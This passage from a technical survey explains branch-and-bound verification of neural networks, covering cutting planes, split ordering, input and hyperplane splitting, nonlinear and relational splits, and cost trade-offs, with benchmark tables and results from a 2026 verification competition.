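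*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reuses the leaves of an earlier tree as the starting list for the next query. These leaves cover every combination of phases, so the new query doesn't need to be narrower than the old one. But the verifier must bound every leaf again, and bounding a very long list can take longer than starting from scratch. The method therefore limits the number of stored leaves and reuses them only under certain conditions.

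### Cutting planes from an integer solver

A clause has no effect until the verifier has fixed the phases of all but one of its neurons, but a linear inequality can tighten a bound before then. In mixed-integer programming, a *cutting plane*, or cut, is an inequality that removes solutions with fractional phase variables but keeps every solution in which each δ is 0 or 1. The joint inequality from the previous section, a1 + a2 ≤ 1 + x1, is an example.

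In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that MIP solvers could quickly solve some problems on which the leading verifiers timed out, sometimes without splitting, because the solvers generate strong cuts first. Their method, GCP-CROWN, adds such cuts to bound propagation. A cut may combine pre-activations, neuron outputs and phase variables from any layers, and each cut has a multiplier that works like those in β-CROWN.

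The cuts come from CPLEX, a commercial MIP solver, with its own branching switched off. CPLEX runs on the CPU while the GPU does the branch and bound, and the verifier collects any new cuts each round. Every cut holds for the whole region, so all subproblems can use it. Since the cuts get stronger over time, GCP-CROWN leaves the hardest subproblems until last, whereas most verifiers start with them.

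The table compares it with β-CROWN on the three networks used in the FSB tests, with 100 properties for each.

| Network | Time, β-CROWN | Time, GCP-CROWN | Subproblems, β-CROWN | Subproblems, GCP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 118.2 s | 4.1 s | 208,018 | 2,581 |
| Wide | 78.3 s | 3.0 s | 116,913 | 2,095 |
| Deep | 5.7 s | 3.9 s | 41 | 111 |

GCP-CROWN solved all 300 properties. Most of its speed advantage over β-CROWN comes from five properties on which β-CROWN timed out after an hour. These timeouts account for 108 of the 118 seconds β-CROWN averaged per property on the smallest network, and 72 of the 78 seconds on the wide one. On the other properties of these two networks, GCP-CROWN was still at least twice as fast on average. On a harder set of 30 properties, GCP-CROWN proved 23, compared with the 11 that α,β-CROWN proved in the 2021 competition.

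The MIP solver limits the size of the networks that can benefit from its cuts. On networks with 14 to 32 million parameters, the cuts proved no additional properties.

### BICCOS: cuts from closed subproblems

Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, get cuts without a MIP solver by turning conflicts into inequalities. If a closed subproblem has k neurons fixed as active and some others fixed as inactive, their method, BICCOS, adds

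(sum of δ over the active neurons) − (sum of δ over the inactive neurons) ≤ k − 1.

The left side reaches k only if every δ matches the closed subproblem. Any other combination of zeros and ones gives at most k − 1, so the inequality excludes exactly the closed combination.

In the small network, the closed subproblem z1 ≤ 0 has no active neurons, so k = 0. The cut is −δ1 ≤ −1, which forces δ1 to be 1 and z1 to be active.

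Unlike the solver's cuts, this cut removes real inputs, such as (−1, 0), where z1 is −1 and y is 2.5. Removing them is safe when proving y > 0, because none of them is a counterexample. But a bound computed with the cut covers only the remaining inputs, so a verifier that stops early must also include the bounds of the closed subproblems before it reports a minimum for the whole region.

Suppose the verifier closes the case in the small network where both neurons are active. The clause "not both active" has no effect until the verifier fixes the phase of one of them, but the corresponding cut, δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1, tightens the bound immediately. The integer encoding already contains a1 ≤ 2δ1 and a2 ≤ 2δ2, so the cut gives a1 + a2 ≤ 2. Then y is at least 0.5 for all remaining inputs, which proves the property without another split.

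The verifier gets this benefit only if it returns to the original problem. The cut adds nothing further down the same tree, for the same reason that a full-path clause adds nothing there. In the subproblem z1 ≤ 0, for example, δ1 is 0, so the cut becomes δ2 ≤ 1, which is always true.

BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the list of phases behind each cut. The version of the small network with neuron C, whose output weight is only −0.01, shows how. If the verifier splits C first and then z1, it closes the subproblem where both are inactive. The resulting cut, δC + δ1 ≥ 1, is useless where C is active. BICCOS scores each neuron on the path by how much its split raised the bound:

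| Step on the path | Bound before | Bound after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| C inactive | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| z1 inactive | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

It tentatively drops the low-scoring neuron C and bounds the subproblem again with only z1 inactive. The bound is still 0.5, so the stronger cut δ1 = 1 is valid everywhere, including where C is active. The same procedure later gives δ2 = 1. With both cuts, the subproblem where C is active needs no more splits, and the tree has four leaves instead of six.

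BICCOS keeps any neuron whose split constraint has a positive multiplier, since that constraint contributes to the current bound. It drops a set percentage of the remaining neurons, starting with the lowest scores, and repeats this until the shortened list no longer proves the subproblem. Each attempt requires another bound computation. BICCOS also explores subproblems with the fewest splits first, because their conflicts are already short.

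The other remedy is to grow several shallow trees before the main search. BICCOS starts each one with different splits and shares the cuts among the trees. It then continues with the tree it has expanded most often.

The table shows how many of 200 properties each version proved.

| Network or benchmark | β-CROWN | Solver cuts | Inferred cuts | Inferred cuts and several trees | Automatic combination | Upper limit |
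|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 123 | 125 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 134 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 157 |
| CNN-B-Adv | 95 | 98 | 104 | 105 | 109 | 130 |
| CNN-A-Mix | 85 | 95 | 94 | 94 | 97 | 106 |

Inferred cuts helped on the two benchmarks with large networks, where solver cuts did not. On a benchmark of 30 properties of smaller networks, inferred cuts raised the number proved only from 20 to 22, while solver cuts raised it to 25 and using both raised it to 26. The automatic version chooses for each problem whether to add several trees, solver cuts or both.

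Adding a search over several trees to inferred cuts increased the number of proofs on two of ten networks and benchmarks, left it unchanged on four and reduced it on four. These measurements don't support Zhou and colleagues' claim that searching several trees significantly boosts performance. The clearest evidence is for the shortened cuts.

Inferred cuts also seem to help on top of clipping, since adding them further raised Clip-and-Verify's totals on the two large benchmarks.

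### Looking for counterexamples first

Once subproblems share clauses or cuts, the order of the search can affect the time needed to prove a true property. Without such sharing, a better order mainly helps to find a counterexample sooner. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, built a verifier for that purpose, called Oliva. It scores each open subproblem by

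λ · (depth / K) + (1 − λ) · (L / L_min),

where depth is the number of splits made so far, K is the number of ReLU neurons, L is the subproblem's lower bound and L_min is the lowest bound. A very negative bound suggests a counterexample. So does a bound that is still negative after many splits, because less relaxation remains to explain it.

One version always expands the subproblem with the highest score. A second version picks a branch at random, often at first and less often as the search goes on, in case the score is misleading.

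With the default λ = 0.5, the depth term adds only 0.003 to the score after 20 splits in a network with 3,172 neurons, while the bound can add up to 0.5. The ranking is therefore close to "lowest bound first", the order that Bunel and colleagues already used. Oliva's main baseline processes subproblems in the order they were created, so Oliva's speedups over it don't show an improvement over Bunel's order.

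The greedy version was up to 81 times as fast as that baseline on a single problem, with a median speedup of 2.2. On false properties of two photograph classifiers, the median speedups were about 2.5 and 3. On true properties, Oliva took about as long as the baseline, as expected, because the verifier has to close every subproblem anyway.

Of 690 problems on five networks, the greedy version solved 539, the baseline 276 and α,β-CROWN 307. The tests ran on an eight-core processor with no GPU listed, which puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage.

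### Splitting several neurons at once

A true property needs a different shortcut. Along a path of the tree, the lower bound usually rises until it passes zero, and ordinary branch and bound computes it after every split on the way. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, skip many of these computations with a method called BMiner:

1. Rank the unstable neurons with an FSB-style score and fix the phases of several at once.
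2. Bound only the resulting subproblem. If the bound is still negative, fix more phases and try again.
3. Once the bound is positive, search back along the path for the first subproblem with a positive bound.
4. For each split up to that point, add the branch with the opposite phase to the list of open subproblems.

Step 3 matters because closing a path after five splits instead of 16 leaves five other branches to check instead of 16. The proof remains valid even if the bound does not rise at every split, because the closed subproblem and the listed branches still cover every input.

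The simpler version of BMiner starts with one additional split and doubles the number at each attempt. The other version uses how fast the bound has risen so far to estimate how many splits it will take to reach zero. If the bound was −2.0 at the start and is −1.5 after four splits, it has risen by 0.125 per split, so the next attempt is at 16 splits.

Ren and colleagues checked how consistently the bound rises along the paths in α,β-CROWN's trees. On four of the five networks, the bound never fell on 97% to 99% of paths. On the fifth, a digit classifier with four hidden layers, it never fell on 72% of paths, but most of the drops were small enough for the next split to make up.

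The estimating version reduced α,β-CROWN's average time by 17% to 29%, depending on the network, and the simpler version reduced it by about 4%. The largest reduction on a single problem was 44.7%. In the worst case, the estimating version went too far down a path and took 16.7% longer. It works best on long paths, because short ones leave little to skip. On one problem, for paths of 16 to 40 splits, it needed an average of 6.3 bounds, compared with 11.2 for the simpler version.

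The same tests included Oliva, which makes it possible to compare results on true and false properties across 500 problems.

| | Oliva | α,β-CROWN | BMiner, simpler version | BMiner, estimating version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True properties proved | 284 | 364 | 366 | 373 |
| Counterexamples found | 44 | 7 | 8 | 12 |

Oliva found by far the most counterexamples but proved the fewest true properties. In total, it solved fewer problems than α,β-CROWN, whereas in its own paper it solved more. The two papers use the same five networks but different sets of properties, and a difference in the share of false properties probably explains part of the reversal.

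BMiner's time savings let it complete only nine more proofs than α,β-CROWN did. The tests ran on eight-core processors, and Ren and colleagues leave GPU parallelisation to future work. A GPU can bound many subproblems in one batch, so skipping some may save less time than it does on a CPU.

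## Splitting inputs and other quantities

A split is valid if its cases together cover every input, so a verifier can split on quantities other than the phase of a ReLU. It can divide the range of an input, a curved activation function, or the difference between two runs of the network.

### Halving an input range

To split an input, the verifier halves its range and bounds the output over each of the two smaller boxes. Plain bound propagation already works on boxes, so it needs no multiplier or LP solver to enforce the split, and neither half can be empty. The verifier recomputes the intermediate bounds for each half because a smaller input range can narrow the pre-activations in every layer. Fixing a neuron's phase, by contrast, often does little to narrow the pre-activations in earlier layers.

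The small network, y = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), needs two such splits if the verifier halves the range of x1 each time.

| Range of x1 | Range of z1 and z2 | Lower bound on y as an expression | Lower bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 | Halve |
| [−1, 0] | [−2, 1] | 1.17 − 0.67x1 | 1.17 | Discard |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | 1.17 − 1.33x1 | −0.17 | Halve |
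| [0, 0.5] | [−1, 1.5] | 1.3 − 1.2x1 | 0.7 | Discard |
| [0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 2] | 1.7 − 1.6x1 | 0.1 | Discard |

Three boxes complete the proof, the same as the number of leaves from neuron splitting. But both neurons are still unstable in every box, so the smallest bound is 0.1 instead of the true minimum, 0.5. Halving the boxes further would bring the bound closer to 0.5.

If the verifier halves x2 first, both halves have a bound of −0.17 and it can discard neither. There are three common ways to choose the input:

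- *Width.* The verifier halves the widest range. Here both ranges have width 2, so this rule can't separate x1 from x2.
- *Gradient.* ReluVal, the predecessor of Neurify, measures each input's influence through the gradient of the output. In the small network, y can fall at a rate of 2 as x1 rises, but it never changes faster than a rate of 1 as x2 changes. A gradient rule picks x1.
- *Estimated gain.* BaBSB, a method from Bunel and colleagues, computes a fast lower bound for both halves of every input and picks the input whose smaller bound is highest. This is another tie here, since the smaller bound is −0.17 either way. Lu and Kumar's average, which gives credit for a finished half, would prefer x1.

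### Five inputs and 784 inputs

The ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks have only five inputs. Of 188 properties of these networks, BaBSB succeeded on 185 (98.40%) within an hour, while Reluplex succeeded on 149 (79.26%) in two hours.

Most of BaBSB's advantage seems to come from recomputing bounds and choosing better inputs to split, so it doesn't show that inputs are better to split than neurons. Bunel and colleagues also tested a version that always halves the widest input range, and its results were close to those of reluBaB, which splits neurons. Both recompute all intermediate bounds. ReluBaB was far ahead of Planet, which uses the same triangle relaxation but doesn't rebuild it after each split. On a subset of 20 properties, choosing inputs by estimated gain instead of width cut the number of subproblems by a factor of about ten. BaBSB spent 1.81 seconds on each subproblem, compared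 with 0.30 for Reluplex, but needed far fewer of them.

Input splitting works poorly on images. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the input-splitting method BaBSB has to compute 1,568 trial bounds before each split, and the split it chooses achieves very little. If a first-layer neuron adds n inputs with equal weights and equal ranges, halving one input range shortens the range of the pre-activation by a fraction 1/(2n), which is 10% for five inputs and 0.06% for 784. BaBSB fell far behind the MIP solver in the BaBSR tests.

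Input splitting doesn't always work on networks with few inputs. It did worst on the TwinStream networks, which have only 5 to 25 inputs. The two copies in these networks cancel exactly once the phases of matching neurons are known, whereas halving an input's range often only shrinks the neurons' triangle relaxations.

### Cutting along a hyperplane

Input splitting can also run forever on a true property. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give the example of a network that outputs the larger of two inputs, both in [0, 1], by computing

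x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1).

The property is that the output never exceeds 1. For any box with sides of length s and t that includes the corner (1, 1), bound propagation gives the output an upper bound of 1 + st/(s + t), which is above 1 however small the box is. Splitting the neuron completes the proof immediately, because the output is x2 in the active case and x1 in the inactive one.

The example depends on the property having no margin. If the output were allowed to reach 1.01, halving each input six times would make the corner box small enough. In practice, a verifier is more likely to run out of time than to encounter a property with a margin of exactly zero, but small margins slow input splitting for the same reason.

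Hjort and Rezine's verifier, DCut, splits the input region along a sloping line or, with more than two inputs, a *hyperplane*. It places the cut where a neuron's pre-activation changes sign, which in the example is the line x1 = x2. Since bound propagation works on boxes, DCut describes each part of the region in new coordinates, with one axis perpendicular to the cut, and uses an LP solver to find a box around that part. This LP contains only the inputs and the cuts made so far, so it stays small even for a large network.

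The new box can be loose. In the example, it gives an upper bound of 1.5 in the active case, no better than before the cut, because it includes points outside the original square. DCut then repeats the bound propagation in the original coordinates with the neuron fixed as active, and the upper bound falls to 1.

The pre-activation of a neuron in a deeper layer is not linear in the inputs, so DCut uses linear lower and upper bounds on it. The neuron is active wherever the lower bound is positive and inactive wherever the upper bound is negative. Elsewhere its phase remains unknown, so a cut can produce three subproblems instead of two. DCut is not guaranteed to finish.

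On the ACAS Xu benchmark, DCut analysed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.53% of cases. In one case, it closed 64 subproblems while ReluVal closed 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of cases, and Hjort and Rezine attribute its slowness to the LP solver. The sloping cuts may not account for the whole reduction in subproblems, since DCut also replaces ReluVal's bounds with the linear relaxation from Neurify.

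### Activation functions that stay curved

Unlike ReLU, the S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh have no straight pieces. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has none either, and neither do the squares and products inside larger models.

For example, the straight line between the endpoints of z² on [−1, 1] is at most 1 above the curve. Splitting at 0 reduces the largest gap to 1/4, and splitting each half again reduces it to 1/16. Each halving divides the gap by four, but no finite number of splits removes it. A verifier that has split every neuron therefore still has a relaxation, and the completeness argument for ReLU splitting no longer applies. The verifier can still prove a property that holds with enough margin.

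*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenBaB, a general splitting method for nonlinear functions that is now part of α,β-CROWN. GenBaB splits the range [l, u] of a value that feeds a nonlinear function into [l, p] and [p, u]. For a product, it splits the range of one factor. If the same value feeds several functions, one split tightens the relaxations of all of them.

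The verifier now has to choose the point p as well as the neuron. The middle of the range can be a poor choice. For a ReLU with range [−1, 3], the middle is 1, and cutting there leaves a triangle over [−1, 1], while cutting at 0 leaves none. GenBaB looks for the p that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines in the two halves. Before verification starts, it does this for many pairs of l and u and stores the results in a table, then looks up the nearest pair during the search. Building the table took between 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and 761 seconds for a recurrent one, and every later query about the same network can use it.

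GenBaB chooses the neuron to split by estimating the new output bound for each candidate. With frozen intermediate bounds, a split changes only the relaxations of the functions that take the neuron as a direct input. The verifier reuses stored results for the later layers and recomputes the linear bound from those functions back to the neuron. It then substitutes a stored linear bound on the neuron in terms of the inputs, which skips the layers in between. BaBSR drops these input terms, so it overestimated the gain from splitting z1 in the small network.

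Shi and colleagues tested each part on classifiers of small colour photographs, with ε = 1/255 and a limit of five minutes. They left out properties that CROWN could prove on its own or that an attack could refute. The table shows their total results for networks with the same activation function.

| Activation | Properties | No splits | BaBSR-style score, split in the middle | New score, split in the middle | New score, stored split points |
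|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 400 | 126 | 138 | 193 | 196 |
| Tanh | 200 | 31 | 42 | 58 | 59 |
| Sine | 300 | 10 | 24 | 111 | 117 |
| GELU | 300 | 104 | 157 | 169 | 186 |

The new score accounts for most of the improvement on sigmoid, tanh and sine. The stored split points help most on GELU, which, like a ReLU, bends mainly near zero. On sigmoid and tanh, the stored points add only four proofs in total, so splitting in the middle already works well for these two functions.

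In models that combine ReLUs with curved functions, it makes sense to split the ReLUs first. Out of at most 300 properties on four vision transformers, the verifier proved 22 without splitting, 235 by splitting only ReLUs and 242 by splitting everything. On a benchmark about operating power grids, it proved 16, 21 and 22 respectively, and no more than 22 could be proved. Splitting a ReLU removes its error completely, which may explain why the other splits added so few proofs.

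### The difference between two runs

Some properties concern two runs of the same network. *Global robustness* requires that whenever two inputs in a region differ by at most ε, their outputs differ by at most δ. A verifier can model this with two copies of the network, but bounding the copies separately ignores that their inputs are close. RaVeN, an incomplete verifier, therefore also tracks the difference between each neuron's values in the two runs.

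Let Δz be the difference between a neuron's two pre-activations and Δa the difference between its two outputs. If Δz lies in [−0.1, 0.1], the basic relaxation allows Δa to reach 0.05 when Δz = 0, even though equal pre-activations give equal outputs.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes this error by splitting on the sign of Δz. If Δz ≥ 0, Δa lies between 0 and Δz, and if Δz ≤ 0, Δa lies between Δz and 0. The paper's verifier, SABRE, uses an adapted BaBSR score to choose which difference to split, and bounds the subproblems by LP.

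Splitting on the sign of every difference still doesn't make the problem exact. If Δz = 0.1, for example, Δa is 0.1 if the neuron is active in both runs and 0 if it is inactive in both, but Δz is positive in both cases. SABRE is therefore incomplete, although it checks whether the pair of inputs from a failed proof is a real counterexample.

The tests compared SABRE with three other methods. Two split single neurons in the two copies, one scoring a neuron by its effect on a single run and the other by its effect on the difference between runs. The third splits differences at random. All numbers exclude the problems that RaVeN solves without splitting, which for ACAS Xu was 42.

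| Benchmark | Problems | SABRE | Single neurons, scored on one run | Single neurons, scored on the difference | Random differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 67 | 12 | 9 | 44 |
| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 54 | 23 | 27 | 44 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 27 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Photographs (CIFAR) | 158 | 23 | 28 | 31 | 8 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 33 | 24 | 23 | 9 |

On ACAS Xu, even random splits on differences solved several times as many problems as well-chosen splits on single neurons, so the type of quantity split mattered more than how the verifier ranked the candidates. On traffic signs, random differences did much worse than single neurons, so the ranking was essential.

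The photographs are the exception, and which method solves more problems there depends on how far apart the two inputs can be. With ε = 1/256, SABRE solved 5 problems and each of the single-neuron methods solved 16. With ε = 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and the others solved 4 each. When the inputs are very close, the ranges of the differences are already narrow, so splitting them removes little error. Fukuda and colleagues add that this network has many more unstable neurons than the similar digit and traffic-sign networks, so each split on a difference has only a small local effect.

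### Adding up the cases

For a proof of y > 0, the case with the weakest bound determines the result. The verifier can add the cases together for other questions, so a split can help even if one case remains unresolved.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) checks whether y > 0 holds with at least a given probability when the input is random. In each subproblem, linear bounds on y and on the split pre-activations give lower and upper limits on the probability that an input belongs to that subproblem and has y > 0. Summing these limits over all subproblems gives limits on the overall probability that y > 0. The verifier repeatedly splits the subproblem with the widest gap between its limits until the overall lower limit reaches the required probability or the overall upper limit falls below it.

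Suppose the inputs of the small network are uniformly distributed over the square and the required probability is 95%. Before any split, a quarter of the square is undecided, so the guaranteed probability is 75%. The split on z1 reduces the undecided part to 1/24 of the square and raises the guaranteed probability to 95.8%, so one split is enough, although it doesn't raise the worst-case bound.

Wang and Tsiotras tested two ways of choosing which neurons to split. One always splits neurons in the earliest layer that still has unstable ones, where the pre-activations are exactly linear in the inputs within the current subproblem. The other uses BaBSR's score but skips neurons whose phase is too uncertain under the current linear bounds. The table compares both with PV, a verifier that splits the input region, by the share of problems each resolved within two minutes.

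| Benchmark | Inputs | PV, input splits | Neuron splits, earliest layer | Neuron splits, BaBSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 100% | 95% | 82% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% | 48% |
| Control tasks (Cersyve) | 2–5 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Language (SafeNLP) | 30 | 42% | 99% | 99.8% |
| Digits (ReluSplitter) | 784 | 19% | 100% | 96% |
| CIFAR100 | 3,072 | 7% | 52% | 57% |

Input splitting does better on two of the three benchmarks with at most five inputs and worse on all those with 30 or more. PV and BaB-prob also differ in how they compute bounds, so the type of split may not explain the whole gap. BaB-prob's theory is exact, but in the tests it estimated the probabilities by random sampling, so almost all of the answers have statistical confidence above 99.99% rather than a strict proof.

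A related task is to find the set of inputs that lead to a given output. The tool PREMAP approximates this set with regions bounded by linear inequalities and refines them by splitting. In the small network, the first linear bound shows that y > 0 whenever x1 < 0.5. Splitting on z1 enlarges the guaranteed region from 75% to 95.8% of the square. The calculation is the same as for the probability, but the result is the region itself.

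### Choosing what to split

The best quantity to split is one where splitting removes much of the error in the output bound without adding much computation per case. This favours starting with the input ranges when there are about five inputs or fewer, and splitting neurons when there are 30 or more. The experiments above provide little evidence for numbers in between. Even with few inputs, the verifier should switch to neurons if many neurons vary together or if the margin is so small that halving input boxes makes little progress.

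A verifier should usually split ReLUs before curved functions, because one split makes a ReLU exact. For a property about two runs, splitting the differences between them is a good start when the inputs can be fairly far apart. Splitting single neurons is better when the differences already have narrow ranges, and a complete verifier needs these splits in any case.

If it isn't clear which kind of split is best, the verifier can try the most promising candidate of each kind and compare the resulting bounds on y. BaBSR scores and input gradients can't be compared directly because they are on different scales. The comparison should also include the time each split takes, since halving an input's range usually means recomputing the bounds in every layer. Fukuda and colleagues leave combining splits on single neurons with splits on differences to future work.

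## Computing time against tightness

Tighter bounds and better splits both take extra time to compute, so they help only if the total time falls. That total is roughly

T = N · t + C,

where N is the number of subproblems, t is the time to bound one of them, and C is the time spent choosing splits. On a GPU, t is the time for one batch divided by the number of subproblems in it. If the batches aren't full, a smaller N barely shortens the search.

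A tighter bound usually lowers the number of subproblems, N, and raises the time needed to bound each one, t. Whether this saves time overall depends on how many splits the proof needs. If every path through the tree has d splits, there are 2^(d+1) − 1 subproblems. Suppose a tighter bound takes eight times as long to compute but makes a quarter of the splits on each path unnecessary. It then reduces the number of subproblems by a factor of about 2^(d/4), so it saves time only when d is greater than about 12.

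| Splits per path, loose bound | Subproblems | Splits per path, tight bound | Subproblems | Total time with the tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 | 3 | 15 | 3.9 times as long |
| 12 | 8,191 | 9 | 1,023 | About the same |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 15 | 65,535 | A quarter as long |

Computing a tighter bound slows down a short proof but saves most of the time a long one would take. Spending more time choosing splits has the same effect, which is why lookahead slowed Marabou down on an easy problem and sped it up on a hard one.

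The number of splits also depends on the margin, the distance between the true minimum of y and zero. Bunel and colleagues varied the margin on small networks and found that properties, whether true or false, were easy to settle when it was large and much harder when it was small. In the small example network, raising the constant from 2.5 to 3.1 would lift the first lower bound from −0.5 to 0.1, so the verifier would not need to split.

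### The exponential worst case

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. A claimed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one, or proving that none exists, is at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Every known algorithm that solves all such problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

One benchmark in the 2026 competition turns a classic problem of this kind into neural networks. The problem is whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, such as "x1 or not x2 or x3". Ladner and colleagues describe networks with one hidden layer, which has c + 2v neurons for c clauses and v variables. The following construction has that size:

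1. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true.
2. Each clause becomes one neuron. For the clause above, the neuron's output is ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
3. The first output, y1, is 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons. With inputs of 0 and 1, it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
4. The second output, y2, adds up x − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5) over all variables. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so y2 ≤ 0 rules out fractional inputs. (The x in each term also passes through a ReLU, so each variable needs two neurons.)

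An input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 is then a solution to the logic problem, and the verifier has to find one or prove that none exists. Splitting the neuron with pre-activation x − 0.5 sets the variable x to false in one branch and true in the other. The largest formulas have 100 variables and up to 500 clauses, which gives up to 600 unstable neurons and 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations of phases. Splitting only the 100 neurons that stand for variables would be enough, but that still allows 2¹⁰⁰ leaves, and checking them all at a million per second would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years.

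Actual searches can be far shorter. Four of the thirteen tools solved all 100 problems in this benchmark, with a time limit of about 100 seconds per problem. For some of the other tools, proving was much harder than finding counterexamples. NNV and n2v, two verifiers from Vanderbilt University, found a solution for all 50 formulas that had one but could not prove that any of the other 50 had no solution.

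### Seconds per subproblem

Bunel and colleagues measured the time per subproblem on 20 properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The last column of the table shows how many subproblems each method could process in two hours at that rate.

| Method | Time per subproblem | Subproblems in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| BaB (halves the widest input range) | 2.11 s | 3,400 |
| BaBSB (halves the most promising input range) | 1.81 s | 4,000 |
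| reluBaB (splits the first unstable neuron) | 1.69 s | 4,300 |
| Reluplex | 0.30 s | 24,000 |
| MIP solver | 0.017 s | 420,000 |
| Planet | 0.0015 s | 4,800,000 |

The first three methods recompute all intermediate bounds by LP in every subproblem, which accounts for most of their time. Planet builds its relaxation only once, so it can process about 1,100 subproblems in the time reluBaB takes for one. To match Planet's total time, reluBaB needs about ten fewer splits per path, since each split doubles the number of subproblems and 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

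It evidently saved more than that on many properties, because it solved far more of the full set than Planet did. Bunel and colleagues show the subproblem counts only in a plot, but they conclude that better bounds and better-chosen splits both greatly reduce the number. The times also depend on the programming language, since Planet is written in C++ and the three slow methods in Python.

On the convolutional digit networks, the extra time per subproblem was no longer worthwhile, and reluBaB solved none of the easy properties within 100 seconds. Solving two LPs for each of the smaller network's 1,226 neurons, at 0.17 seconds per LP, would take about seven minutes, so reluBaB might not have finished even the first subproblem.

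### Changing the number of unstable neurons

The number of unstable neurons is a better measure of how hard a network is to verify than the total number of neurons. A network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, has at most 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of phases, while one with 200 ReLUs, all unstable, has up to 2²⁰⁰.

In 2018, when exact verification of even small image classifiers was often out of reach, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, reduced this number during training. They added a penalty for each neuron to the quantity that training minimises:

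penalty = −tanh(1 + u · l).

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape. If a neuron is stable, u and l don't have opposite signs, so u · l is at least 0 and the penalty is low. If it is unstable, u · l is negative and the penalty can rise to almost 1. For z1 in the small network, u · l = −4 and the penalty is 0.995. The penalty curve is steepest at u · l = −1 and almost flat at −4, so it mainly stabilises neurons that are only slightly unstable.

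Training needs l and u at every step, so Xiao and colleagues computed them with interval arithmetic instead of LPs. Interval arithmetic can only overestimate the number of unstable neurons, so the penalty covers every neuron that is actually unstable.

A strong penalty cut the number of unstable neurons in a digit classifier by 84% and let a MIP solver verify it 65 times as fast, but lowered its accuracy by one percentage point. Weaker penalties made verification 4 to 13 times as fast and lowered accuracy on digits by less than half a point. On small colour photographs, verification was only 1.6 to 3.7 times as fast, and accuracy fell much more. The solver had two minutes per image. Each table cell shows the result without the penalty, then with it.

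| Images and size of pixel changes | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 98.9% → 98.7% | 95.1% → 95.1% | 91.6% → 94.3% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 97.8% → 97.3% | 91.6% → 92.1% | 78.0% → 80.7% |
| Photographs, 2/255 | 64.6% → 61.1% | 51.6% → 49.9% | 45.5% → 45.9% |
| Photographs, 8/255 | 50.7% → 40.5% | 31.3% → 26.8% | 7.1% → 20.3% |

In the last row, the network became less accurate and easier to attack, yet the solver proved almost three times as many images robust because it finished in time more often. A higher share of images proved robust therefore doesn't always mean a more robust network.

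Sparse weights had an even larger effect on digits. Without them, the solver proved robustness for 19% of the images it tried, given an hour for each. When Xiao and colleagues trained the network to have small weights and set the smallest to zero, the figure rose to 89%, given two minutes for each image. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Weights of zero make the LPs smaller, so much of the gain here probably came from solving each subproblem faster.

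Splitting one neuron can also stabilise others during a search. *VeriStable*, the verifier introduced in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), looks for these stabilised neurons, which leaves fewer combinations to check.

It is also possible to make a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* describes a tool for this, ReluSplitter, which turns stable neurons into unstable ones. A simple identity shows how this can work. If a neuron's pre-activation z lies in [1, 3], the neuron is always active, and

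ReLU(z) = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

Both new neurons have pre-activations in [−1, 1], so they are unstable, and the triangle relaxation of each allows an error of up to 0.5 where there was none before.

ReluSplitter modifies a network without changing its function, so the correct answer stays the same. A verifier that gives different answers for the original and modified networks must be wrong about one of them. The 2026 competition included 120 problems made with ReluSplitter, some with the original networks and some with the modified ones. The two leading tools solved all 120. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved only 28 of the 96 true properties.

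### The 2026 competition

The main track of the competition had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. Each team chose one of several cloud computers that cost the same to rent. The table lists seven of the thirteen tools, and its last column counts incorrect results and missing counterexamples.

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Faulty results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
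| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

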